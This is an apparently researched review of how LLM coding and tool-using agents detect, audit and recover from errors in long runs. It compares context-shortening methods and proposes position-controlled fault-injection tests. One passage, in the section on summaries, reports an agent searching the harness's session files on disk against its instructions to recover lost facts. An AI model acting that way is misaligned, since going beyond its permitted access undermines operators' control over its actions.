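Zhao and colleagues studied 610 successful runs by the same coding agents in addition to the failed runs. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

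The 92% and 37% figures are not directly comparable, because a response in a failed run counted only if it came before the point of no recovery, while successful runs had no such cutoff. In failed runs, the first outward sign of trouble typically came after that point, so many of the agents had little or nothing to respond to in time.

In one failed run, a GPT-5 agent tried at step 2 to enter a repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Until then, its context contained no error message to notice, so the agent could only have caught the mistake by checking which folder it was in.

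The causes of the decisive errors also suggest that position played a limited role. Agents ignored contradictory evidence in 4.1% of the failed runs and misread a tool's output in 4.4%. In 30.7%, they acted on an assumption they hadn't checked, and in another 14.9% they neglected an explicit task requirement. Such requirements are usually near the start of the context, so position could have contributed to some of the errors in this last group. But the decisive errors tended to come early, when the instructions were often still fairly close.

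Some agents noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent passed the point of no recovery and then spent most of its remaining time repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents wasted after that point.

### Errors that agents repaired

Agents fix many of their mistakes, even in runs that eventually fail. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. Each run had one critical error, the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, and there were 331 other errors in total. The agents later repaired 205 of these 331 (62%), while 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and never used the number.

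Adding back the 50 critical errors lowers the share of repaired errors to 54%, but agents still repaired most errors in a sample made up entirely of failures. The figure is rough because the annotators often disagreed about what happened to an error (their agreement score was 0.378, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The counts also don't show how soon agents made the repairs. If agents fix most errors within a step or two, they could have a high repair rate and still use old signals poorly.

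Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, report much less recovery. They examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. They counted as mistakes only decisions that change something and lead away from any path to a solution, which excludes small slips that Qi's annotators would have counted. After its first mistake, an agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had returned an error. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

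The software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but solved 72% of the tasks, whereas the computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, since a failing software test can expose an error that the agent missed and a passing one can confirm the repair. This explanation is plausible, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. A failing test puts a new error signal at the end of the context, so the agent can respond to that signal without finding the earlier one.

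### Auditors and the length of the record

Qi and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as auditors, whose only job is to find the error. They gave each model failed runs from seven sources and asked it to name the critical step. The last column below shows the models' average accuracy.

| Source of the runs | Average length | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
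| CaptainAgent teams | 9 steps | 40% |
| Customer service | 29 steps | 46% |
| Research questions | 29 steps | 30% |
| Magentic-One | 52 steps | 18% |
| Online shopping | 52 steps | 22% |
| Simulated household | 60 steps | 13% |
| Large coding tasks | 120 steps | 14% |

Accuracy generally fell as runs got longer, but there were exceptions. The models did better on customer-service runs than on CaptainAgent runs, which were a third as long, and at least as well on coding tasks as on household runs, which were half as long. When Qi and colleagues grouped the runs by length, existing methods got 35% to 50% right on short runs and less than 15% on long ones.

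Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if it names the exact step. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time in a run of nine steps and about 0.8% in a run of 120. The 14% score on the coding tasks is therefore about 17 times the chance rate, while the 40% score on the CaptainAgent runs is only about 3.5 times the chance rate. The test also truncated long records when it prompted the models directly, so the models may not have seen all the evidence.

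The researchers' own system, TRAJDEBUG, covers the whole history instead of cutting part of it. It checks one step at a time, with nearby steps in detail and distant ones as short summaries, and records which errors the agent later resolved. With the same underlying model, this raised accuracy from 17.4% to 24.4% on the coding tasks and from 42.8% to 52.8% on customer service, though TRAJDEBUG still named the wrong step in about three out of four coding runs.

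*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a less demanding task. The models labelled every step in 1,000 mostly short records as correct, neutral or harmful, and were prompted to analyse the steps one by one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly and identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of the records.

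On the longest quarter of the records from each source, the models' accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points at identifying the first error and by 3.8 to 13.5 points at labelling individual steps. The smaller drop is better evidence that length itself makes auditing harder, because each step has three possible labels however long the record is. But harmful steps could also explain this drop. Failed runs contained more of them than successful runs did, and were longer in three of the four sources. The stronger models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to call steps correct too often, so they would lose accuracy on such runs at any length.

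Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in longer runs, mostly from software and computer-use tasks. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Mistakes also came in clusters. In software runs, the error rate was 3.0% for steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% for steps that followed a wrong one, and in computer-use runs the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An auditor therefore often has to pick the first mistake out of a string of them, which is harder than noticing that something went wrong.

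The same team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled records, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models did. Poor auditing is therefore at least partly due to a lack of training in finding errors. Newer general models may also do better than those tested.

### Does it matter where the error lies?

Grouping records by length doesn't show much about the effect of position, since an error can come early or late in a long record. Qi's and Fan's papers both chart where errors occur, but not how often auditors found them at each position. *TrajAudit* breaks its results down by position, but as noted earlier, its low accuracy on early errors may reflect how those errors develop. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an auditor's error rate on one agent's records may not apply to another's, and names a preregistered test of record length as the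 next step.

*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) reports an older experiment that did move the error, in computer code. It used 15 real security flaws, five of each of three kinds, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker's input run as a database command. For each flaw, the researchers built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, using other code from the same file or project as filler, and moved the faulty function through each file in steps of 500 characters. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, had to report whether the file contained a flaw of the given kind and copy out the faulty line.

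The models missed more flaws towards the end of the longer files, a pattern Sovrano and colleagues call "lost in the end". Detection had no separate dip in the middle, and it fell more steeply with position than with file size. When the models named a wrong line in the longer files, that line was usually within the first 6,000 characters.

A preference for recent text would predict the opposite, because the file came after the question in the prompt, so a flaw at the end of the file was among the last things the model read before answering. The researchers suggest that the models had learned a shortcut, since most flaws in the researchers' collection of real files lay within the first 10,000 characters. The answer format may also have contributed, because the models had to name only one faulty line, and a model that chose the first suspicious line would tend to miss a real flaw further down.

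The largest files had only about 6,000 tokens and all six models are now old, so the result is best treated as historical evidence. The same applies to a related finding in *If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that Llama 3.1 8B found the faulty line less than 5% of the time in code of more than 300 lines. The paper's method directed the model's attention to each line in turn and used a separately trained classifier to interpret the resulting changes in attention. It scored up to 5.3 times higher than other approaches, though some of that gain may be due to the classifier.

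The code models missed late flaws and guessed locations that were too early, while *TrajAudit*'s system missed early errors and guessed locations that were too late. A fixed preference for one part of the context can't explain both results. The type of material being checked probably matters more. A flaw in a file has no later symptoms, whereas an early mistake in an agent's run often causes visible problems later, which can draw an auditor to the wrong step.

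### What being told to search repairs

Unlike the agent that made the workshop booking, an auditor told to check it has a reason to go back to Priya's calendar, and current models are good at finding a passage once they know what to look for. The instruction also counteracts models' tendency to check less when their context is long, though perhaps only partly, since the models in Fan's test had to go through every step and still did worse on long records.

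In a small experiment, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into scripted customer-support runs. A model with 14 billion parameters, told to check each step, caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. When the same model saw only the user's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged clean runs just as often. The faults left the reply unchanged, so the model could not have detected them. The model told to check each step could also read the steps, so the improvement isn't due to the instruction alone. The conditions were also favorable, because each fault was isolated in an otherwise correct run, whereas Rahman's records contain strings of natural mistakes.

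Searching can't help if the auditor doesn't have the information that the error contradicts. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a coding run and judge whether the run was already unrecoverable. The model caught 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it had the task's main requirements. For runs that failed because the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%.

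Even when the record contains the information that reveals an error, the auditor has to connect the two. In Qi's customer-service runs, 52% of the critical errors conflicted with the task's instructions and 46% with something earlier in the record. In one run, an airline agent offered at step 25 to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class. The system prompt, at the start of the context, required all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The offer looks fine on its own, so an auditor has to compare two distant passages to see the mistake.

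A search can also raise more false alarms. When Sovrano and colleagues split their files into smaller pieces and had the models check each one, the share of flaws found rose by over 37% on average, but the models flagged more sound code. They might flag a database query as unsafe because the code that made its input safe was in another piece. Some of Rahman's auditors flagged too many correct runs, while others missed real failures.

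Auditors also have an advantage over working agents because they don't have a task to finish. When Kraishan instructed agents to check every result while they worked, it made almost no difference to how often they noticed errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent auditor reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of their 95 failed runs. They based this estimate on the records without running such an auditor, and Rahman's results suggest it is optimistic for the models available at the time.

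After an error is found, it still has to be repaired. Qi and colleagues turned their system's diagnoses into advice and had an agent retry the failed tasks. Average success across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a simpler auditor, which only read the record and named a step, raised it to 87.3%, so the more accurate diagnosis added little. The experiment had no group that retried without advice, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself. The agent also started each task afresh, so it did not have to undo work built on the error.

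## Deleting, summarising or keeping old errors in the history

An agent or auditor can use an old error only if the record still contains it. In long runs, the harness often shortens the record to save money or stay within the context window, which can move, reword or remove an error. Shortening removes text that might distract the agent from an error, but it can also delete the only evidence that something went wrong.

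### One warning under each method

In the workshop example, the warning that Priya's calendar is incomplete is the last line of a tool result from step 4, and the agent picks a day at step 40. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, 850 of them tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) measured a similar share, 84%, in a coding agent. If the harness keeps everything, the warning is 36,000 tokens back, 10% of the way into the context.

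Truncation removes text beyond a limit. If the harness keeps only the start of each tool result, the warning never reaches the agent, because it is the last line. If it keeps both ends and drops the middle, the warning remains. A harness can also truncate the whole history, for instance by keeping only the last five tool calls, in which case the warning disappears at step 9.

Masking replaces old tool results with a short placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", but keeps the agent's calls and reasoning. If the ten latest results stay visible, the warning disappears at step 14. Some harnesses exempt error messages. If the harness here classified the warning as an error and kept the calendar result, masking the other old results would bring the warning closer to the end. The 26 masked steps of about 150 tokens each and ten full steps after it would total 13,900 tokens instead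 of 36,000. Its relative depth would hardly change, at about 9%.

In summarising, or compaction, a language model replaces older steps with a short account of them. Lindenbauer's version summarises 21 steps at a time and leaves at least the last ten untouched. At step 40, the context would hold the instructions, a summary of steps 1 to 21 and 19 full steps. If the summary mentions the warning, the warning is about 19,000 tokens back, very near the start of the context. The summary might instead say only that Priya is free after 14 May, which would make the agent's mistake look like an established fact.

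*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces folding, in which the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, such as checking everyone's calendar. When the agent finishes the subtask, it writes a return message, and the harness deletes the rest of the branch. A harness can also save long outputs to files and give the agent a pointer, or retrieve old records and put them back into the context.

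| Method | What is left of the warning at step 40 | Distance | How the agent can see the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The whole line | 36,000 tokens | It is still in the context |
| Keeping only the start of each result | Nothing | None | Request the rest |
| Masking | Anything the agent wrote about it | About 14,000 tokens | Read the calendar again |
| Summarising | Anything the summary mentions | About 19,000 tokens | Read the calendar again |
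| Folding | Anything the return message mentions | Depends on later steps | Read the calendar again |
| Saving to a file | A pointer, perhaps with a preview | Depends on when the agent opens the file | Open the file |
| Retrieval | The whole line, if selected | Usually a few thousand tokens | It is back in the context |

*When the harness decides success* (2026) distinguishes information that an agent can look up again from information that it can't. For example, an agent can easily reread a calendar, but it can't safely repeat a payment call to see a timeout message again.

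Harnesses often combine methods. The harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) always keeps the instructions and the latest turns in full. When the history passes a first limit, the harness replaces bulky old results with stubs and stores the originals, which the agent can recall. If the history still exceeds a second, higher limit, a model summarises the oldest part. An old error message could therefore be replaced by a stub, then reduced to a phrase in a summary or left out altogether.

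### Masking and summarising in coding agents

Experiments that compare these methods mostly measure task success and cost. Lindenbauer and colleagues ran a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, with a limit of 250 turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old results masked | Old steps summarised |
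|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% / $1.12 | 15.0% / $0.55 | 16.0% / $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% / $0.51 | 24.6% / $0.46 | 24.8% / $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% / $1.29 | 54.8% / $0.61 | 53.8% / $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% / $0.41 | 35.6% / $0.18 | 36.0% / $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% / $0.56 | 36.4% / $0.24 | 31.4% / $0.25 |

Shortening the history usually halved the cost and had little effect on the solve rate. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, whose solve rate fell 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant. Most coding tasks apparently don't depend on the exact text of tool results from more than ten turns back.

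Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a summary obscures the signs that a run is failing, so the agent carries on when it should stop. This would directly affect whether agents notice errors, but the Gemini figures give it little support. The same model averaged 50 turns with the full history, which contained every sign of failure, and masking gave the shortest runs even though it also removed old error messages.

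They then had the summarising model add a critique of the run to each summary. On 150 tasks, this made the runs even longer and didn't raise the solve rate. But the critique didn't use any new test results, so the model writing it may have missed the same errors as the agent.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks, with context limits from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Shortening the history helped less as the limit rose, because its main benefit was to keep runs from ending when the context overflowed. It did not help by changing how agents worked, so the results are little evidence on whether a shorter record makes errors easier to notice.

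### When old results mislead

In some tasks, though, old results cause mistakes. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had GPT-5 enter the items of 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software until the unallocated amount was zero. Each tool result contained a snapshot of the form, which went out of date as soon as the agent changed anything. They ran all 50 tasks five times with the full history, with only the last five tool calls, and with the last five calls plus a short summary of earlier ones.

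| | Full history | Last five calls | Last five calls and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71.0% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
| Failures from acting on an out-of-date form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Failures from stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Other failures | 30 | 29 | 14 |

With the full history, agents often failed because they acted on an old snapshot. Dropping old calls nearly eliminated that mistake, but agents stopped too early twice as often because they could no longer see how much of the bill remained. The summary restored that information without bringing back the old forms.

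An out-of-date form resembles a quiet fault. It is well formed and was correct when it arrived, and only a later result shows it is now wrong. An error message the agent has already dealt with goes out of date in the same way. Lodha and colleagues classified failures after the fact and didn't measure whether agents noticed the conflict between old and new forms.

Keeping only the last five calls doesn't help everywhere. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, used nearly the same rule as a baseline for three models on three benchmarks, which covered app use, office work and customer support. The rule did worse than the full history in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations. Some of these tasks need exact details from much earlier. In one, the agent found its coworkers' account records at step 9 and needed them at step 33 to send payments. In the expense task, by contrast, the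 latest form showed most of what the agent needed.

For search agents, the effect of masking depends on both the model and the search tool. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the last five tool results visible and masked older ones. With a strong search tool, masking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on hard research questions from 62.9% to 74.6%. The strongest models on the same questions gained little or nothing, and Tongyi-DeepResearch fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on one set of live web questions but gained 8.0 on another, so a model's general ability alone doesn't determine whether masking helps.

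Masking can change many individual answers even when its average effect is near zero. For Qwen3.5-35B, it corrected about three times as many wrong answers as it made right answers wrong, but for GPT-OSS-120B the two numbers were about equal. Questions that went from right to wrong also took more turns, because agents had to search again for pages they had already read.

The attention measurements help explain why masking often does little harm. Tool results made up over 85% of the text, but when three of the models began new reasoning, only 25.6% of their attention went to those results, while 53.7% went to their own earlier reasoning. Attention was much lower for tool results from before the latest turn. Agents also tended to reopen the latest page or the first one, and reopened those in between much less often.

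If errors follow the same pattern, masking matters most for the ones the agent hasn't noticed. If the agent has written that Priya's calendar is incomplete, that remark stays in its reasoning after the harness masks the calendar. Otherwise, masking removes the only trace of the warning. The warning might have had little influence from the middle of the record anyway, but the agent could still have found it there if it later had a reason to check.

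### Leaving failures visible

Some agent builders argue that a harness should leave failures in the history so the agent can see what it has tried and do something else. This conflicts with the finding that the text of a failed call can lead a model to repeat the call. The disagreement is partly about whether to keep the call, the error message or both.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues exempted error messages from masking for this reason, and tested the choice with two small models on 100 questions. Masking old error messages along with other old results raised the share of page-opening calls that failed from 18.6% to 22.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model. These are the most direct figures on removing old error messages, though they measure later mistakes rather than whether the models noticed the errors. The researchers report no confidence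 intervals, so small differences between the models mean little.

The failed calls stayed visible in both versions, so masking the error message left a bad call in the history with nothing to show that it had failed. This may be the worst combination, because the model can still copy the call but no longer has the evidence against doing so. In Gumaan's experiments, the error message barely reduced repetition, but those models were smaller and the test covered only the next call.

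Together, the two studies suggest that a harness should treat a failed call and its error as a unit. It could keep both, or replace both with a short description of what failed. The usual form of masking separates them by keeping every call and hiding every old result. Exempting errors from masking works only if the harness recognises them. It would keep "HTTP 503: Service Unavailable" but probably not a calendar returned as a success with a warning in its last line.

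### Summaries that outlast their evidence

Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* that a summary can preserve a conclusion after the observations behind it have gone. For example, a coding agent might inspect several files, decide that one function causes a bug and change it. If a test later fails, the summary still contains the agent's conclusion about the cause, but the agent can't reread the observations that led to it or check whether the same files support another explanation.

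The risk is greatest for quiet faults. A model writing a summary has the same trouble as the agent in spotting a plausible but wrong value, and it has to decide what matters before later events make that clear. At step 4, for instance, there is no sign yet that the line about missing entries will matter.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, measured how well facts survive repeated summarising. Ten facts appeared only in a coding agent's conversation, and the harness compacted the history 108 times. The first summary dropped the facts, and they were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. Towards the end, the agent was searching the harness's session files on disk to reconstruct them, against its instructions. The study tested facts rather than errors, and an error that had stopped the agent's work might be more likely to get into a summary.

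Lost information could also make agents repeat themselves. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 16 runs of a small coding agent whose harness compacted the history at about 14,000 tokens. Of 83 exact repeats of a read, command or question, 53 came after a compaction. This doesn't prove that compaction caused them, since an agent has more past actions to repeat late in a run. Having the harness restore the last finding from the agent's code-exploring helper to the context after each compaction made no measurable difference to how many tasks the agent solved.

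Folding gives the agent more control, because the agent writes the return message when it completes a subtask instead of at an arbitrary length limit. Sun, Lu and colleagues compared folding with summaries and with the full history, using a 36-billion-parameter model on research questions and SWE-bench Verified. Before extra training, the agent solved 42.0% of the research questions and 49.2% of the SWE-bench tasks with folding, 38.6% and 48.8% with summaries, and 47.8% and 55.2% with the full history. After training designed for folding, the folding agent solved 62.0% and 58.0%, while an agent trained with the full history solved 54.0% and 57.4%.

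Part of that gain came from the special training. With the same ordinary training as the other agents, the folding agent solved 56.7% and 56.4%. These results show that an agent can learn to do well with most of its intermediate steps deleted. The experiment measured only success and tool use, so it doesn't show whether the agent's return messages include the doubts and anomalies that arose along the way.

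### Originals that agents don't open

Keeping the original outside the context seems to avoid this loss, but the agent still has to open it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied logs from a program that connects coding agents to online services. When the program cut off a long response, the agents never asked for the next part. In two outside sets of logs, agents sometimes did ask, so the habit isn't universal. But models also rarely used the recall tool in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' harness, and having it didn't raise accuracy.

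Petrova and colleagues also tested position within the visible part of a result. Five models had to pick the file that needed fixing from a list of up to 50. Sorting the list by keyword put the right file first in 70% to 72% of cases, up from 50%, but changed accuracy by less than 3 points for every model. Whether the right file came first therefore made little difference when the list was short and the question was direct.

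Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, examined more closely the effect of saving output to a file. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a geochemistry simulator, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the context, cutting the middle out of very long ones. In the other, the harness saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, and the agent could read any lines of the file.

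The simulator is deterministic, so the researchers could rerun everything the agents had written and see where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the right value in 65.0% of runs with the pasted report and 62.5% with the table of contents. When it also saw that value, it answered correctly in 95.3% of runs with the pasted report but only 82.4% with the table of contents.

The main reason was that the GPT models often didn't open the report. With the table of contents, they skipped it in 42% to 60% of runs and answered from a smaller file that they had asked the simulator to write. The numbers in that file had more decimal places. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, while the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options.

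To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful run on 131 questions and continued from that point under both conditions. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling the agents which file to trust raised their accuracy to about 99% in runs where they saw the right value, but telling them to round correctly didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs, and neither it nor GPT-5.4 showed a detectable overall loss of accuracy.

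The result suggests how an agent could miss an error, although nobody planted one in these reports. If the report had contained a warning that the calculation was unreliable, an agent that read only its own file of numbers would probably not have seen it. The warning's position would not have mattered, because it would never have entered the context. A pointer works well when the agent knows that it needs the original, but a fault with no obvious sign gives the agent no reason to open it.

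### Bringing old evidence back

The harness can instead control when old records return. In Zheng's system, the agent keeps a short list of facts, hypotheses and unfinished work, with links to the supporting records in an archive. If a new failure appears, or the agent withdraws a fact or reopens work, the harness can bring back the records for work that seemed finished.

Zheng and colleagues tested this step separately on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs of each. The agent solved 80.0% when the harness could restore only records linked to current facts and unfinished work, and 86.9% when the harness could also restore records from completed work after a sign of trouble. The cost was about the same. Restoring the most recent records instead gave 80.9%, and restoring records by word matching gave 83.3%. The older records that the full system restored came from an average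 of 18.5 steps earlier.

This is good evidence that old observations can help an agent recover from a new failure. It doesn't cleanly test position, because the restored records were absent in the other conditions. The comparison with the full history is a cleaner test, since that history contained everything and the agent still solved only 68.0% of the tasks with it. But Zheng's system also tracked the agent's progress and limited excessive inspection, so moving the evidence closer can't explain the whole gap.

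Old evidence is also often relevant in ordinary work. CarryOn uses a small trained model to choose which parts of the history the agent sees at each step, in addition to the latest interaction. Evidence at least ten steps old made up 30.7% of the model's selections in app tasks, 31.2% in office tasks and 48.8% in customer support. In 40.2% of runs, the model selected a piece of evidence again after leaving it out for at least one step.

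Those figures record which evidence the selector chose, but don't show whether the agent needed it. In one test on 168 app tasks, Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the selector with a rule that kept the most recent evidence. Success fell from 79.8% to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks in a single run. Removing the agent's short progress notes had a larger effect, lowering success to 66.1%.

Even relevant memories often go unused. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 coding runs with three memory systems, which supplied stored lessons and facts while the agent worked. The solve rate stayed within 0.4 points of the rate without memory. Most of the supplied entries were irrelevant, but agents also left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. This is one of the few studies of whether agents used the old information they received, but the judge was a language model, and not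 all the entries were records of the current run.

Zheng's harness also needs a trigger to restore a record, such as a failed test, but the workshop agent can book 20 May without anything failing. The harness might still restore the calendar if the agent had linked it to the belief that Priya was free that day. The warning would then appear close to the point of decision, though the agent could still overlook it.

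## Varying context position in fault-injection tests and training

A tester can save an agent's run at the moment a fault arrives, add irrelevant text in different places, and let the agent continue from each version. This changes the error's position but keeps the task, the fault and the step the same. Several teams have built parts of such a test, but nobody appears to have run the whole thing. The method could also produce training data.

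### One saved run, five layouts

Suppose a calendar tool fails at step 10, when the agent's record is 10,000 tokens long. The tester saves the record and the state of every file and account the agent can change, then makes copies that differ only in their padding. No work depends on the fault yet, so the tester has nothing to undo.

Padding after the fault moves it farther from the end of the context, while padding before it lengthens the context without changing that distance, as in the earlier server-log example. Five layouts are enough to distinguish the main explanations.

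| Total length | Padding before the fault | Padding after the fault | Context depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 25% | 30,000 |
| 160,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 160,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 81% | 30,000 |
| 160,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 25% | 120,000 |

If only the fault's distance from the end of the context matters, agents should notice it equally often in both layouts where it is 30,000 tokens back, even though one context is four times as long as the other. If only relative depth matters, they should notice it equally often in the two layouts with the fault at 25% depth. Comparing the two layouts with nothing after the fault isolates the effect of context length.

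The tester would run each layout with a loud fault and with a quiet one, and test each fault both in a tool result and in a user message. To change the role without moving the fault, every version could contain a tool result followed directly by a short user message, with the fault in one and neutral text in the other. That makes 20 conditions with a fault, and another 10 with a correct result in the same place would bring the total to 30.

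Saving the run after the fault also guarantees that every agent receives it. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 of the 450 runs assigned to one fault condition never received a fault, for instance because the agent made no tool call. Random faults can also reach the model less often than the configured rate. The test harness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) selects 20% of calls for a fault by default, but its published pseudocode then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 2% of calls would therefore return an error to the model (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Drawing faults separately for each call also leaves a fault's depth in the context tied to the task step where it occurs.

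Padding after the fault complicates the test if it consists of further steps by the agent. The context then includes the agent carrying on as if nothing had happened, and models tend to imitate their own earlier behaviour. One solution is to have the agent request many results at once, as the agents in *ParaRecover* do. The harness returns the faulty result together with irrelevant logs, and the tester changes only their order. Whatever the order, the agent's next turn is its first chance to respond to the fault.

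This version can't show whether an agent returns to an error it has already passed over. To test that, the tester needs a second version in which the agent has already ignored the fault and done unrelated work. Both versions matter in practice, and they could easily produce different results.

### Padding that adds length but no clues

The padding should be ordinary output from the same kinds of tools, taken from unrelated tasks that went well. Random characters would be easy to generate, but they could make a normal-looking error stand out, and no real tool returns 100,000 tokens of them. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes a similar method for conversations, which keeps every fact the task needs and adds unrelated threads that the speakers have already resolved.

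The content of the padding can matter more than its length. Gamage (2026) tested whether models kept following formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points, after the harness added 20 long descriptions of cloud-computing tools (*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*). A control used descriptions with the same structure but replaced their content with monitoring-data vocabulary. The meaning of the original descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the drop in rule-following in the two models tested with this control. The control did not match the originals exactly in length, averaging 620 tokens per description rather than 482.

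The simplest way to match the padding in a position test is to use exactly the same padding text in every layout of a given length and change only its position. This is better than matching word counts, because texts with equal word counts can have different token counts. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matches word counts when it replaces a model's old replies with neutral text.

The padding also has to be free of clues. A log containing "connection failed" might make the agent more likely to look for errors, or lead it to investigate the wrong one. A log that includes Priya's real appointments would give the agent evidence that the calendar is wrong.

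In one fault from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this only by reading the reservation again. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread it, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and none of those checks came before the agent first relied on the change. The number of runs in which the agent treated the false report as true rose from 76 to all 115.

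In the main runs of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 cases. In only 17 of those 101 had the agent received the contradicting evidence before it first used the report. In 27 the evidence arrived later, and in 57 it never arrived. A test of whether agents notice errors should therefore use quiet faults where the wrong value and the evidence against it are in the same result, so that padding moves both together. A separate test could vary the distance between them.

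Even then, some faults are too hard to be useful. He and colleagues also changed the return date of a trip to a date before the outbound flight, with both dates in the same result. The agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs. The noticing rate for such a fault cannot fall any further. The tester should therefore first run a small pilot and keep quiet faults that agents notice about half the time.

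Finally, the tester has to check that each fault was delivered as planned. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired every faulted run with a clean run on the same input and used an automated audit to confirm that the expected difference was present. A similar audit could check token positions and search the padding for error words, names from the task and the correct value.

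### Noticing at each depth

The tester should subtract false alarms from the noticing rate, measuring them in runs with the same length and padding but a correct result in place of the fault:

N(d) = P(report | fault at depth d) − P(report | correct result at depth d)

Kraishan's fault-free rate of 26.8% can't be used at every depth, because the false-alarm rate may also change with position. Suppose agents report 90% of recent faults and 27% of recent correct results, so N, the difference, is 63 points. For old faults, the report rate falls to 80%. If false alarms also fall, to 17%, N is still 63 points, so the agents report less often but distinguish faults from correct results just as well. If false alarms rise to 37%, N falls by 20 points to 43, twice the 10-point drop in the raw report rate for faults. Either could happen, since long contexts reduced checking in the experiments by Rodionov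 and colleagues, while Serval's model raised more false alarms as its history grew.

As in Kraishan's experiment, the judge shouldn't know which runs had a fault. An agent that checks without saying so, for example by reading the calendar again, should also count as having noticed.

Recovery needs its own baseline because padding can lower success on ordinary tasks even without a fault. The tester should therefore compare a faulted run with clean runs that have the same padding. Clean runs also differ among themselves, so the tester should continue each saved run several times without the fault and, like Kraishan, use the agreement between those clean runs as the baseline. A checker that tests for the correct final state would be better still, where the task has one.

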